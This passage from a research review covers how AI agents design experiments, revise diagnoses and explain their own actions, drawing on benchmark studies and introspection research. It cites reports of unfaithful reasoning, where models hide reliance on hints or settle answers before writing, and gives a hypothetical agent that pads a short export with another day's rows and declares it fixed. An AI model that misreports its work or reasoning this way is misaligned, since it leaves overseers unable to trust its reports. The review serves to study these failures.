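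The structured method succeeded about as often as letting the model revise its tests after each failure, but it cost more. For one project, it cost $4.62 instead of $3.87. It also led the model to declare the two versions equivalent more often when it had found no difference, and most of those verdicts were wrong. An agent that can't find a test to separate two causes should not conclude that no such test exists.

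*EvoSCM*, from September 2026, applies the idea to scientific questions with many possible answers. The agent keeps several causal models, each a set of equations describing which variables affect which others. Each round has three steps.

1. The agent looks for an experiment on which the models' predictions differ most.
2. It records every model's prediction, runs the experiment and compares the results, as the first section described.
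3. It revises the models that failed, then checks the new versions against all earlier results and discards any that contradict them.

The checks in the last step prevent an agent from explaining the latest surprise at the cost of results it had already explained.

In tests on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics, GPT-5.5 agents with EvoSCM scored 75% for explaining the laws, compared with 52% for those without it, and needed fewer experiments. In a biology test, agents using GPT-5.6 Luna had to work out which genes regulate which others in 45 simulated networks. Agents with EvoSCM recovered the whole network in 77% of runs, compared with 19% for the basic agent.

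When the agent kept its causal models but chose experiments at random, its physics score fell from 75% to 47%. The score also fell, to 63%, when the agent kept only one causal model instead of four rival models. But random choice is a weak baseline, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the method is than having a competent agent choose experiments by ordinary judgement with the same causal models.

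### A benchmark for planning experiments

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tests that judgement directly. An agent must identify which of 20 known mechanisms governs a simulated chemical reaction in which a catalyst turns one substance into another. It can run five experiments, choosing the starting amounts of the two substances and the catalyst for each. Software fits all 20 mechanisms to the noisy measurements and reports how well each fits. The benchmark contains 200 such reactions.

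Kuroki and colleagues compared ten language models with two methods that involve no reasoning about mechanisms. One spreads the five experiments evenly over the possible conditions. The other, Bayesian optimization, uses earlier results to predict which conditions will leave the least uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 identified more mechanisms than either method. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as the evenly spread experiments, and the other five models did worse.

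A program that calculated expected information did best. After each experiment, it simulated 100 possible next experiments under every mechanism and chose the one expected to reduce the entropy most, much as in the export table. The program had an advantage because it could run simulations, while the language models had to predict the results without them. But agents can also use software, so when the possible causes can be simulated, it makes sense for the agent to propose them and for a program to choose between the tests.

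The benchmark also helps show which steps the models find hard. Two of the ten models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded 1,200 pieces of reasoning on four steps: updating beliefs, describing how the remaining mechanisms differ, designing an experiment to test that difference, and predicting its results under each mechanism. Kuroki and colleagues excluded the grades that either model gave its own reasoning. All ten models were good at updating, and most could describe the differences. Scores for design and prediction varied much more, and models that scored higher on these two steps tended to identify more mechanisms.

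An agent can know the rival explanations and still propose a poor experiment. In one case, two agents had narrowed the answer to the same few mechanisms. One proposed using very little of the starting substance, because one mechanism should then slow or stall while others kept going. The other proposed adding some of the final product to see whether the reaction would "reset", although the product had no direct connection to the difference the agent was trying to test.

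The evidence about how well models predict results is firmer than the evidence about how well they design experiments. Two human experts graded a sample of 60 cases, and both largely agreed with the automatic graders about which models predicted well. One expert also agreed strongly with the graders about design, but the other agreed only moderately. Instructions to go through all four steps improved the prediction scores of all nine models that received them. But the changes in how often the models found the right mechanism ranged from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 4.5, and none was clearly different from zero.

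In this benchmark, the true mechanism was always on the list. In *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents had to come up with it themselves. They explored an artificial world after learning a rule that every visible object acts independently, but several objects could actually be parts of one hidden individual. One version of the harness made agents keep rival explanations with predicted outcomes and choose tests that could refute them. The number of runs without any intervention fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39, but agents made on average only 0.26 more of the 18 possible discoveries, a difference that could be due to chance. Tests can separate only the explanations an agent has thought of, so an agent whose tests keep failing to settle the question may need new hypotheses more than further tests.

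### Tests that are unsafe, costly or impossible to repeat

A poor experiment in these simulated worlds only wastes a turn, but a test on a real system can cause damage. If the harness sends every finished export to a client, turning off duplicate removal could cause some customers to be billed twice. The harness should therefore write test results to a separate folder. If there were still a 1% chance of sending the wrong file, and correcting that would take 1,000 minutes, the risk would add 10 minutes to the expected time for a 20-minute test.

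An agent can often observe the job instead of changing it. For example, it can count the records in the source file or follow one missing customer through the job. If that customer is in the source file but disappears at the filter, the agent has found a cause for that one case within minutes. It should check several more customers before blaming the filter for all 600.

An informative test may not be worth the effort. Suppose the filter and the duplicate removal arrived in the same update, and going back to the previous version would repair both. The filter test would still provide one bit of information, but mostly by separating two causes that have the same remedy. Counting the records in the source file would be enough to decide whether to undo the update. The agent should ask which results would change its next action, then choose the easiest test that could produce one of them.

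Some evidence disappears if the agent waits. The nightly copy will overwrite the source file, so the agent should save the current one first. Repairs can also destroy evidence. If the agent refreshes the source file and changes the filter together, a full count will show that the problem is gone but not which change fixed it. De Kleer and Williams assumed that measuring a device doesn't alter it, but an agent that can edit files has to make sure that its tests don't alter what it is testing.

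When an event can't be repeated, the agent can still look for records that would differ depending on the cause. If a connection dropped last Tuesday, the database's log should show a disconnection during the export. If the filter caused the error, the log should show a normal end to the session, and the missing customers should share whatever property the filter tests. Looking up an old record can serve as an experiment that separates the causes, as long as the agent states what it expects to find under each cause before it looks. If the surviving records fit both causes equally well, the agent should report both with their probabilities.

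## Whether agents change a diagnosis when the evidence contradicts it

Suppose the time filter drops 600 valid customers, but the export agent decides that its source file was short. It copies 600 rows from another day's file into the output. The harness now counts 10,000 rows, so the agent concludes that the repair worked and its diagnosis was right. The 600 customers are still missing, the output contains 600 rows that don't belong there, and tomorrow's export will be short again.

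Adding the rows would have restored the count whatever the cause was, so the agent has learned nothing about the cause. A working repair supports a diagnosis only if it would have been less likely to work had the diagnosis been wrong. This repair would have failed if the harness had checked for the missing customers instead of counting rows.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced 90 different problems into running clusters of real software services and asked agents to diagnose and then repair each one. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, diagnosed the problem correctly in 73% of runs when there were no unrelated disturbances. Its repair succeeded in 84% of the runs with a correct diagnosis and 54% of those with a wrong one. A successful repair therefore raises the probability that the diagnosis was right from 73% to only 80%, while a failed repair lowers it to 49%.

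Agents repaired problems they had misdiagnosed in two main ways. Some recognized a symptom and applied a standard remedy without understanding the cause. Others saw that the failure persisted and formed new hypotheses until something worked. Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. The benchmark scored only the diagnosis submitted before the repair, so it marked some agents wrong that later corrected themselves. Agents can thus respond to a repair that visibly fails, but they seem to respond less reliably to contrary evidence from an experiment, which they have to interpret.

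### Repair without diagnosis in an artificial gene network

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) used 60 artificial organisms to test whether agents change a diagnosis when the evidence contradicts it. Each organism has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals and three measurable traits. Each also has one hidden fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is always on, which pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. All the names are invented, so knowledge of real biology doesn't help.

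1. The agent experiments by blocking, raising or lowering genes or switching on signals, and sees how the traits respond. Its budget for most organisms is 31 experiments.
2. It names the faulty component and the type of fault. It can't change this answer later.
3. It attempts a repair, which succeeds if the traits return to their healthy ranges.

The agent gives its diagnosis before the repair because it could otherwise try repairs until one worked and then blame whichever gene it had changed. The table shows the average scores on the 20 medium-difficulty organisms. A diagnosis that named the right component but the wrong type of fault received half credit.

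| Model | Repair | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |

Every model scored higher on repair than on diagnosis, although the gap means little for GPT-4o. Doing nothing scored 15% on repair, because in three organisms the abnormal trait was so close to its healthy range that random noise could move it into that range. The other figures are also rough because each is based on only 20 organisms. For example, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's diagnosis score runs from about 31% to 79%.

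An agent can repair an organism without finding the fault because a change to one gene can compensate for a fault in another. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test environment and includes a session in which Opus 4.6 ran 21 experiments and concluded that gene G012 was stuck at high activity. The model blocked G012 and every trait returned to its healthy range, but the actual fault was that gene G018 was stuck at low activity. According to a note added to the paper in November 2026, errors in the original software affect some of its results, so figures from this environment may change.

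### Evidence the agents had but didn't use

Running too few experiments doesn't explain most of the agents' misdiagnoses, and neither does a lack of experiments that could identify the fault. In sessions where a model ran more experiments than its own median, it diagnosed 26% of faults correctly, compared with 29% in its other sessions. Gogleva and colleagues also simulated every possible fault under every available experiment, and found that the experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms.

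For 43 organisms, an available experiment could distinguish the true cause from at least one false cause that also fitted the initial symptoms. Agents working on these organisms chose such an experiment 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choice. In 91% of sessions they ran at least one before committing to a diagnosis, but only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct. The agents usually had time to follow up, since they ran a median of 16 more experiments after the first discriminating one.

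The 91% figure is weaker evidence against the agents than it first appears. If about one experiment in five is discriminating, an agent that picks 15 at random has a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.808¹⁵). An agent may therefore run such an experiment without planning to or knowing which causes it separates. One discriminating experiment may also not be enough to identify the true cause. In 39 of the 43 organisms, the available experiments could rule out every false cause, but in 15 of those 39, no single experiment could. Some wrong diagnoses therefore came from incomplete evidence rather than from ignoring decisive evidence.

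In one session, an agent suspected a fault in gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fit the true fault more closely than a fault in G008, though none was decisive by the study's standard. The agent ran 14 more experiments and then blamed G008. It ran a decisive test only after committing to that diagnosis, when it could no longer change it. In that test, a trait measured 0.60, but a fault in G008 should have given 0.79. The agent's repair succeeded despite the wrong diagnosis.

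*LUCA* reports a case in which the evidence was easier to interpret. A signal that is always on can have the same effects as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent can tell them apart by switching the signal on, which should change nothing if it is already on. Agents ran this test before committing to a diagnosis in 36 of the 56 sessions in which a signal was at fault. An agent named the right signal in only one of the 56 sessions, and it got the type of fault wrong.

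### Finding the step that fails

To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same evidence with different amounts of help. They took the record of one session for each of the 43 organisms and cut it off just before the diagnosis. All but one of these records came from Opus 4.6. They also tested the models on single experimental results without context.

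| What the model was given | Range of accuracy across the models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible causes and what each predicts | 0.97–1.00 |
| The whole record, two possible causes and what each predicts for every experiment | 0.88–1.00 |
| The whole record and two possible causes | 0.51–0.74 |
| The whole record | 0.37–0.77 |
| No record; the model ran its own experiments | 0.09–0.58 |

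The models could find the decisive result in a long record when they knew what each cause predicted. Without the predictions, every model did worse, and the weakest did no better than guessing between the two causes. The median drop was 0.35, and it was the same when the researchers repeated these two tests with records from Qwen 3.5. The last two rows are harder to compare with the others because the model had to name the fault itself, from as many as 43 possibilities.

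In another test, the researchers assigned each model one of two causes as its current hypothesis and showed it a result alongside what each cause predicted. When the result explicitly contradicted the hypothesis, the models abandoned it in 94–100% of cases. They were sometimes too willing to change, switching in 5 to 13 of 43 cases, depending on the model, when a result fitted both causes equally well.

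Weak experiments also contributed to the failures. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of the faults from its own experiments but 37% from the supplied records. Opus 4.6 diagnosed 58% either way, which isn't surprising, since nearly all the supplied records were its own.

The models seem to have trouble mainly with working out what each possible cause implies for each experiment. In a network where every gene can affect several others, that requires nearly a working model of the whole network. But the version with predictions also told the models how much random noise to expect, which may account for part of the improvement. The researchers also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, which left little room for calculation. Models that could write longer replies or run a simulation might do better.

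### Whether written predictions would help

These results are a good reason to add a prediction for each candidate cause to the reference record in the first section, which has only one prediction. However, an agent's own predictions might not bring the same improvement. The researchers' predictions were reliable because they came from a simulator that contained the true network. An agent would have to derive its own, which is the step where the models struggled, and Gogleva and colleagues didn't test whether writing them down helps. Protocols that require agents to update their beliefs, such as Takahara and Mizoguchi's, don't solve this problem, because the agent still writes the predictions.

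A wrong prediction can lead an agent to reject the true cause. Suppose the export agent predicts that if the time filter is dropping rows, turning it off will give 10,000 rows, give or take 50. The filter is dropping rows, but turning it off also lets in 300 records created after the job began, so the export contains 10,300. The agent wrongly rules out the filter. Without a written prediction, it might have noticed that the missing rows had come back.

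The risk depends on how hard the prediction is. In a three-stage export, an agent can usually work out where each fault would remove rows. For a complex system, it's safer to have a program calculate the predictions where possible. Writing a prediction down also helps when it is wrong, because a person or another program can check it. In the export, a reviewer could see that the agent had not accounted for the new records.

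### Testing a cause in both directions

Agents that had both raised and lowered the faulty component's activity before settling on a diagnosis were right 71% of the time. Those that had changed it in only one direction were right 4% of the time, and those that had never changed it were always wrong. Every model was most accurate when it had tested the faulty component in both directions.

Testing the export in both directions could mean turning off the suspected filter to see whether the rows return, then adding it to a working version of the job to see whether rows disappear. If both happen, it's much harder to argue that the count recovered for an unrelated reason.

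Gogleva and colleagues give two possible explanations for the pattern. Opposite changes to the same component may make the evidence easier to interpret, or an agent may test a component more thoroughly because it already suspects the right one. The G008 session fits the second explanation, since the agent tested the wrong component in several ways and still blamed it. Testing more components in both directions also didn't make a model better overall. DeepSeek V3 did this about twice as often as Opus 4.6 but diagnosed fewer than half as many faults. A fair test would make agents try both directions on randomly chosen components and check whether their diagnoses improve.

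### Unused evidence in scientific work

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in more realistic work. They tested agents that used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B on tasks in eight areas, such as identifying molecules and simulating materials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and conclusions in a sample of the agents' written records and marked the links between them.

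In 68% of the records, the agent collected evidence that it never used. In 26%, it revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence. One agent compared a measured spectrum with a simulated one for the molecule it suspected. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester," but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, reasoning that simulations can contain errors.

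The 68% is the share of records in which the agent left at least one piece of evidence unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The 26% is the share of all records in which the agent revised its hypothesis, including records in which nothing contradicted it, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four. Of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left evidence unused in the highest share of records (81%), but it also revised its hypothesis in the highest share (41%). The figures for GPT-OSS were 35% and 13%. A model that collects more evidence has more opportunities both to leave some unused and to revise its hypothesis.

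The labelling method may also exaggerate the problem. The labelling model was instructed to mark only links explicitly supported by the text and to omit uncertain ones, so evidence that an agent used without saying so would count as unused. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels they reviewed, but this supports the accuracy of the marked links more than it shows that the model found every link.

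Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two simple harnesses, so their conclusion that better harnesses alone can't repair these failures is too broad. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of 5,000 attempts to trace faults in software services, also found that failed investigations left decisive evidence unused more often than successful ones. The paper introduces DiagGuard, a prototype designed to counter the errors found in the study. DiagGuard raised accuracy at locating faults by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of model, agent framework and benchmark tested.

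### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

Changing the evidence is a more direct way to test whether an answer depends on it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity and cell types. For each question, they prepared one dataset without the evidence for the correct answer and another that supported a different answer. The same agents then worked on each version in separate runs.

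With the original data, agents using Claude models scored 95%. They scored 83% with no data at all, so they could answer most questions from prior knowledge or by elimination. When the data was reversed to support a different answer, they gave that answer in only 61% of runs. The Claude agents scored 41% on a stricter measure, which counted a correct answer only if the agent also followed the reversed evidence and, when the evidence was missing, either changed its answer or reported a problem.

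Agents often noticed that something was wrong but didn't act on it. One question was which gene identifies a certain type of cell, and the researchers had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". In 35% of runs with missing evidence, the Claude agents stated that the question couldn't be answered from the data, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

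The question format was partly responsible, because the agents had to choose one of the options. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and in none of the runs with the original data. A diagnosis form should therefore let an agent answer that it doesn't know the cause.

It can be reasonable to keep an answer when the data contradict it. When Sonnet 5 found that a gene known to be active in the eye's rod cells appeared to be active in cone cells instead, it decided that the data were mislabelled, and a human biologist might well have done the same. But such reasoning can't explain every case, because most agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when the reversal was biologically unremarkable, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, agents changed their answer to match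 it only 67% of the time.

Prior knowledge seems to have been a large part of the reason. In ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with the original data hardly changed. They followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could therefore analyse the data, but with the real gene names they often gave the answer they already knew. An engineering agent could similarly blame the usual cause of a familiar error message despite evidence against it.

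This study covers few questions, but its models are much newer than those in the other two. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra were similar to those for the Claude models, so the problem isn't limited to older models or to one company.

### What written reasoning reveals about a model's beliefs

All three studies concern faults or facts outside the agent, such as a broken gene network or the structure of a molecule. No agent was asked to revise an explanation of its own mistake, so the results don't show whether that would be harder.

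The gene-network and altered-data studies draw their evidence mainly from agents' choices and answers, while Ríos-García and colleagues draw theirs from what the agents wrote. That text is a good guide to an agent's beliefs only if the agent records when it changes its mind.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS with the models' internal activations. They trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in the text. On easier questions, which mostly required recall, the classifiers could often identify the answer long before the text revealed it. In effect, the model had settled on an answer but kept writing as though it were still deciding. On harder questions, the text and the activations matched more closely, although some gap remained for GPT-OSS.

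Models wrote that they were reconsidering almost only in responses where the classifiers also detected a large shift in the expected answer, so the stated change was usually real. The evidence was mixed on whether the shift happened at the same point in the text. Written reasoning is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to what a model believes. The 26% figure may leave out some revisions that the agents never wrote down, especially on easier tasks.

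A model can also acknowledge contrary evidence without changing its conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models on conclusions that new information could weaken. GPT-5 mini recognized that the information weakened the conclusion in 95% of cases but correctly judged whether the conclusion still held in only 20%. Qwen3-32B showed almost no such bias when it reasoned at length before answering. An agent may therefore note that a result counts against its diagnosis and still keep the diagnosis. A harness can prompt the agent for its diagnosis again after each test and compare the answer with the agent's next action. If the agent has noted that the filter is not at fault but starts to rewrite it anyway, the harness should stop the agent before it changes the job.

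## Whether a model knows why it acted

Suppose someone asks the export agent why it copied the filter that left out customers without a postcode, and it replies that it assumed the filter removed only test accounts. The log shows that the agent copied the filter, but not what it assumed. The agents in the last section diagnosed things outside themselves, such as gene networks and molecules, and an experiment could contradict their diagnoses. An agent's account of its own reasons is harder to check, and it is tempting to believe because nobody else seems able to observe those reasons.

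An agent's account of why it acted would deserve some trust if the agent could introspect, meaning that its reports about its internal states depended on those states and not only on what an observer could see. The alternative is confabulation, in which the agent gives a false account without intending to deceive and presents it as knowledge. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone can't distinguish the two. Even a true statement may involve no introspection, since a model can correctly describe itself as a neural network just because its training taught it to.

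### The argument for distrust

The case against taking such accounts at face value runs as follows.

1. An explanation is new text that the model writes after the act.
2. What the model draws on when it writes the explanation need not include the process that caused the act.
3. Training rewards explanations that sound plausible.
4. A model will therefore tend to produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so plausibility is weak evidence of truth.

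The first premise holds for any explanation given afterwards. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a self-explanation as a separate computation that starts from the answer already given and could reconstruct a story from that answer alone. But this computation may still use information from the earlier one. As a model processes text, it computes activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the network, and later words can draw on the activations of earlier ones. When the export agent explains its filter, the activations from when it wrote the filter may still be available.

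Lindsey showed that models sometimes use their earlier activations when asked about their own output. He put a word that Claude Opus 4.1 had not chosen, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally disowned the word as an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have relied on its earlier activations. This rules out the strongest form of the argument, that a model can only reread its own words. But the model was wrong to accept a word it hadn't chosen, so access to earlier activations doesn't guarantee a true account.

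Whether an agent keeps this access depends partly on its harness. The activations for a passage depend on everything before it, so the same model can rebuild them by rereading exactly the same text. If the harness asks for a reflection in a new prompt, with a shortened log or without the agent's earlier reasoning, the activations change, and the agent explains its action more as an outside observer would.

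Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) supports the second premise with an example. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced the internal pathways that produced its answer. One pathway estimated the size of the sum. Another worked out the last digit, which had to be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

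Carrying the 1 is a valid way to add, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation. The tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, but the pathways it found don't resemble carrying a 1. In another test, the model claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation. They also found a case where the model's account was accurate. It wrote that it was working out the square root of 0.64, and it had internally computed the square root of 64.

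Anthropic's suggested reason for the addition case also supports the third premise. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples. Nothing in that process compares an explanation with the computation it describes. Ordinary training works this way, but training can be done differently, and several of the studies below reward explanations for being accurate.

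The conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose half of an agent's explanations are true, and that 90% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones are convincing. The probability that a convincing explanation is true is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53, so the reader learns almost nothing from how convincing it is. This doesn't show that explanations are usually false, and only experiments can establish how often they are true.

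### The same difficulty in people

Psychologists debated this question about people long before language models existed. In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly all said no.

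A 2023 experiment found something very similar in language models, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). When the correct answer always came first in a prompt's multiple-choice examples, models tended to pick the first answer to the next question too. When they were asked to explain their choice, they generally gave other reasons.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised the main objection to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978, arguing that their question was unfair. Each shopper made one choice, but the effect of position appears only in a comparison of many shoppers' choices. A shopper aware of every thought they had might truthfully report that the last pair looked best. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon added that people can often report accurately what they are attending to during a task, and that errors arise mainly when a question makes them infer causes afterwards.

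The objection matters for agents too. An export agent that has seen only one run can't tell from it that it copies old filters whenever a script is in view. While working, though, it might still accurately report that it is unsure what the filter does. But unfair questions don't account for every wrong explanation people give. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a patient whose brain hemispheres could not communicate. Each hemisphere was shown a different image, and the patient chose pictures to match, a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The speaking hemisphere hadn't seen the image that prompted the choice of the shovel, but the patient readily explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

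### Beating an equally informed observer

Nisbett and Wilson also argued that people who had only heard a situation described gave much the same reasons as people who had been in it. An explanation that outsiders can also produce is not evidence of inside knowledge, even when it is correct. Researchers can test a model in a similar way, by checking whether its reports about itself are more accurate than those of an observer with the same external information. Philosophers and AI researchers call this advantage privileged access.

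*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied the test to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four models wrote sentences at low and high temperatures and then judged which setting had produced them. Other models judged the same sentences using the same prompts. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging other models', according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A sentence written at high temperature often looks odd, so any competent reader can guess the setting. The result is weak evidence against introspection in general, because temperature affects the choice of words outside the network, where the model may have nothing to sense.

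A fair comparison should give the observer the same log as the model, and the same training if the model has had any. Otherwise the model may do better only because it has more information or has practised the task. The result also depends on what the model has to report. Three abilities are easily confused.

| Ability | Question for the export agent | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting its behaviour | Would you copy the filter from another old script? | Give it such scripts and count |
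| Detecting an internal state | Did you register that the filter might drop real customers? | Measure or alter its activations |
| Naming the cause of a past action | Why did you copy this filter? | Change the supposed cause and rerun the step |

### Predicting its own behaviour

*Agentic Large Language Models* also describes the best-known positive result, from *Looking Inward* (2024). Researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate, so it seemed to have information about itself that the records didn't contain.

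Untrained models did much worse. Most of them predicted their own behaviour hardly better than they predicted another model's. Only GPT-4o beat the strategy of always guessing the most common answer, and it did so narrowly. A model can also predict itself without examining its internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that it may instead simulate what it would do. Asked how it would answer a question, it can work out the answer and report that. Another model can't do this as well because it would work out its own answer instead.

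Some models can also describe habits that training has given them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa should buy. Each character had a hidden formula that weighted five properties, such as price and noise. The researchers generated the weights at random so that common sense wouldn't help the model guess them. The model saw only which option was right. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to state the weights.

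Early in training, the model already chose well. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it stated. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to describe its preferences. A model can therefore acquire a habit well before it can describe it, and some models never learn to describe it. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their stated weights ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

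Atkinson and colleagues also examined the weights of 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same characters, but only one described its preferences accurately. The researchers scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to describing. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern for both tasks, the average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The accurate reports thus seem to draw on some of the same information as the choices, which is good evidence of real self-knowledge in this narrow setting. But the models were reporting stable preferences, and an agent could know that it tends to trust old scripts without knowing whether that tendency caused a particular mistake.

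### Detecting an internal state

To test detection, Lindsey needed to know what the model's activations contained, so he added a known concept to them. In experiments first released in 2025, he recorded the activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern representing the concept. He then told the model that a researcher might insert a thought into its mind, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

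Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. A trial counted only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect a thought. The insertions also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. These controls make it hard to dismiss the successes as luck.

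In one failed trial, with "ocean" inserted, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept evidently affected what the model wrote, even though the model denied detecting the concept. An agent could likewise act on an assumption and sincerely deny having made it. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognized the inserted concept.

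Researchers also dispute what the model detects. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed the prompt instead of the activations, by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an inserted thought in these trials. Even when the models could choose between a changed prompt, an inserted thought and no change, they couldn't reliably tell the cases apart. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sense that something is odd. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, so those models may be able to tell the difference.

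A sense that something is odd would also explain the results in Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open models, which could often detect an insertion without being able to identify the concept. When the models guessed wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. A warning that something has gone wrong could still help an agent decide when to check its work, even without details, but any details the agent adds may be invented.

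*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where in the text the model locates the intervention. This is better evidence of a link between a model's internal state and its reports than the reports alone. Other states seem to have no such link. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave a model an internal state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still read it from the activations at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports than the matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

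Models may even defend a false belief about themselves. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers altered how open models internally represented a user's request, then had the models quote the request. The models invented accounts to support the altered version. These models had only 7 to 32 billion parameters and no training in introspection, so larger models might notice the change.

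Other apparent successes did not require access to internal states. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that had been derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers chose labels unrelated to the input's meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the most common label. Detection of inserted concepts is stronger evidence because the visible input doesn't reveal the insertion. However, models detect these concepts unreliably, and most such studies involve states that researchers created artificially.

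### Naming the cause of a past action

An agent needs the third ability to diagnose its own mistakes, and untrained models often lack it. Several researchers have tested for it by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer. If the model chooses that answer with the hint and a different one without it, the hint changed its answer, and an accurate explanation should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models that reason at length before answering. When these models used a hint, they acknowledged it in their reasoning less than half the time, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

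Reasoning models still do better than models without extended reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which they described their reasoning substantially more faithfully, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints, so the problem isn't merely an artifact of the hint tests. Models sometimes contradicted themselves by giving the same answer to two opposing questions, with different reasoning each time.

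A newer test also counts the opposite error, in which a model says it relied on a hint that made no difference. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to end with a line stating what they had relied on. The researchers then ran each question four more times without the suggestion. If the model had given the suggested answer but repeated it in at most one of the four runs, they counted the suggestion as influential. If it repeated the answer in three or four runs, they counted the suggestion as having made no difference.

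Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. The other two did so more often but less selectively.

| Model | Credited suggestions that mattered | Credited suggestions that didn't |
|---|---|---|
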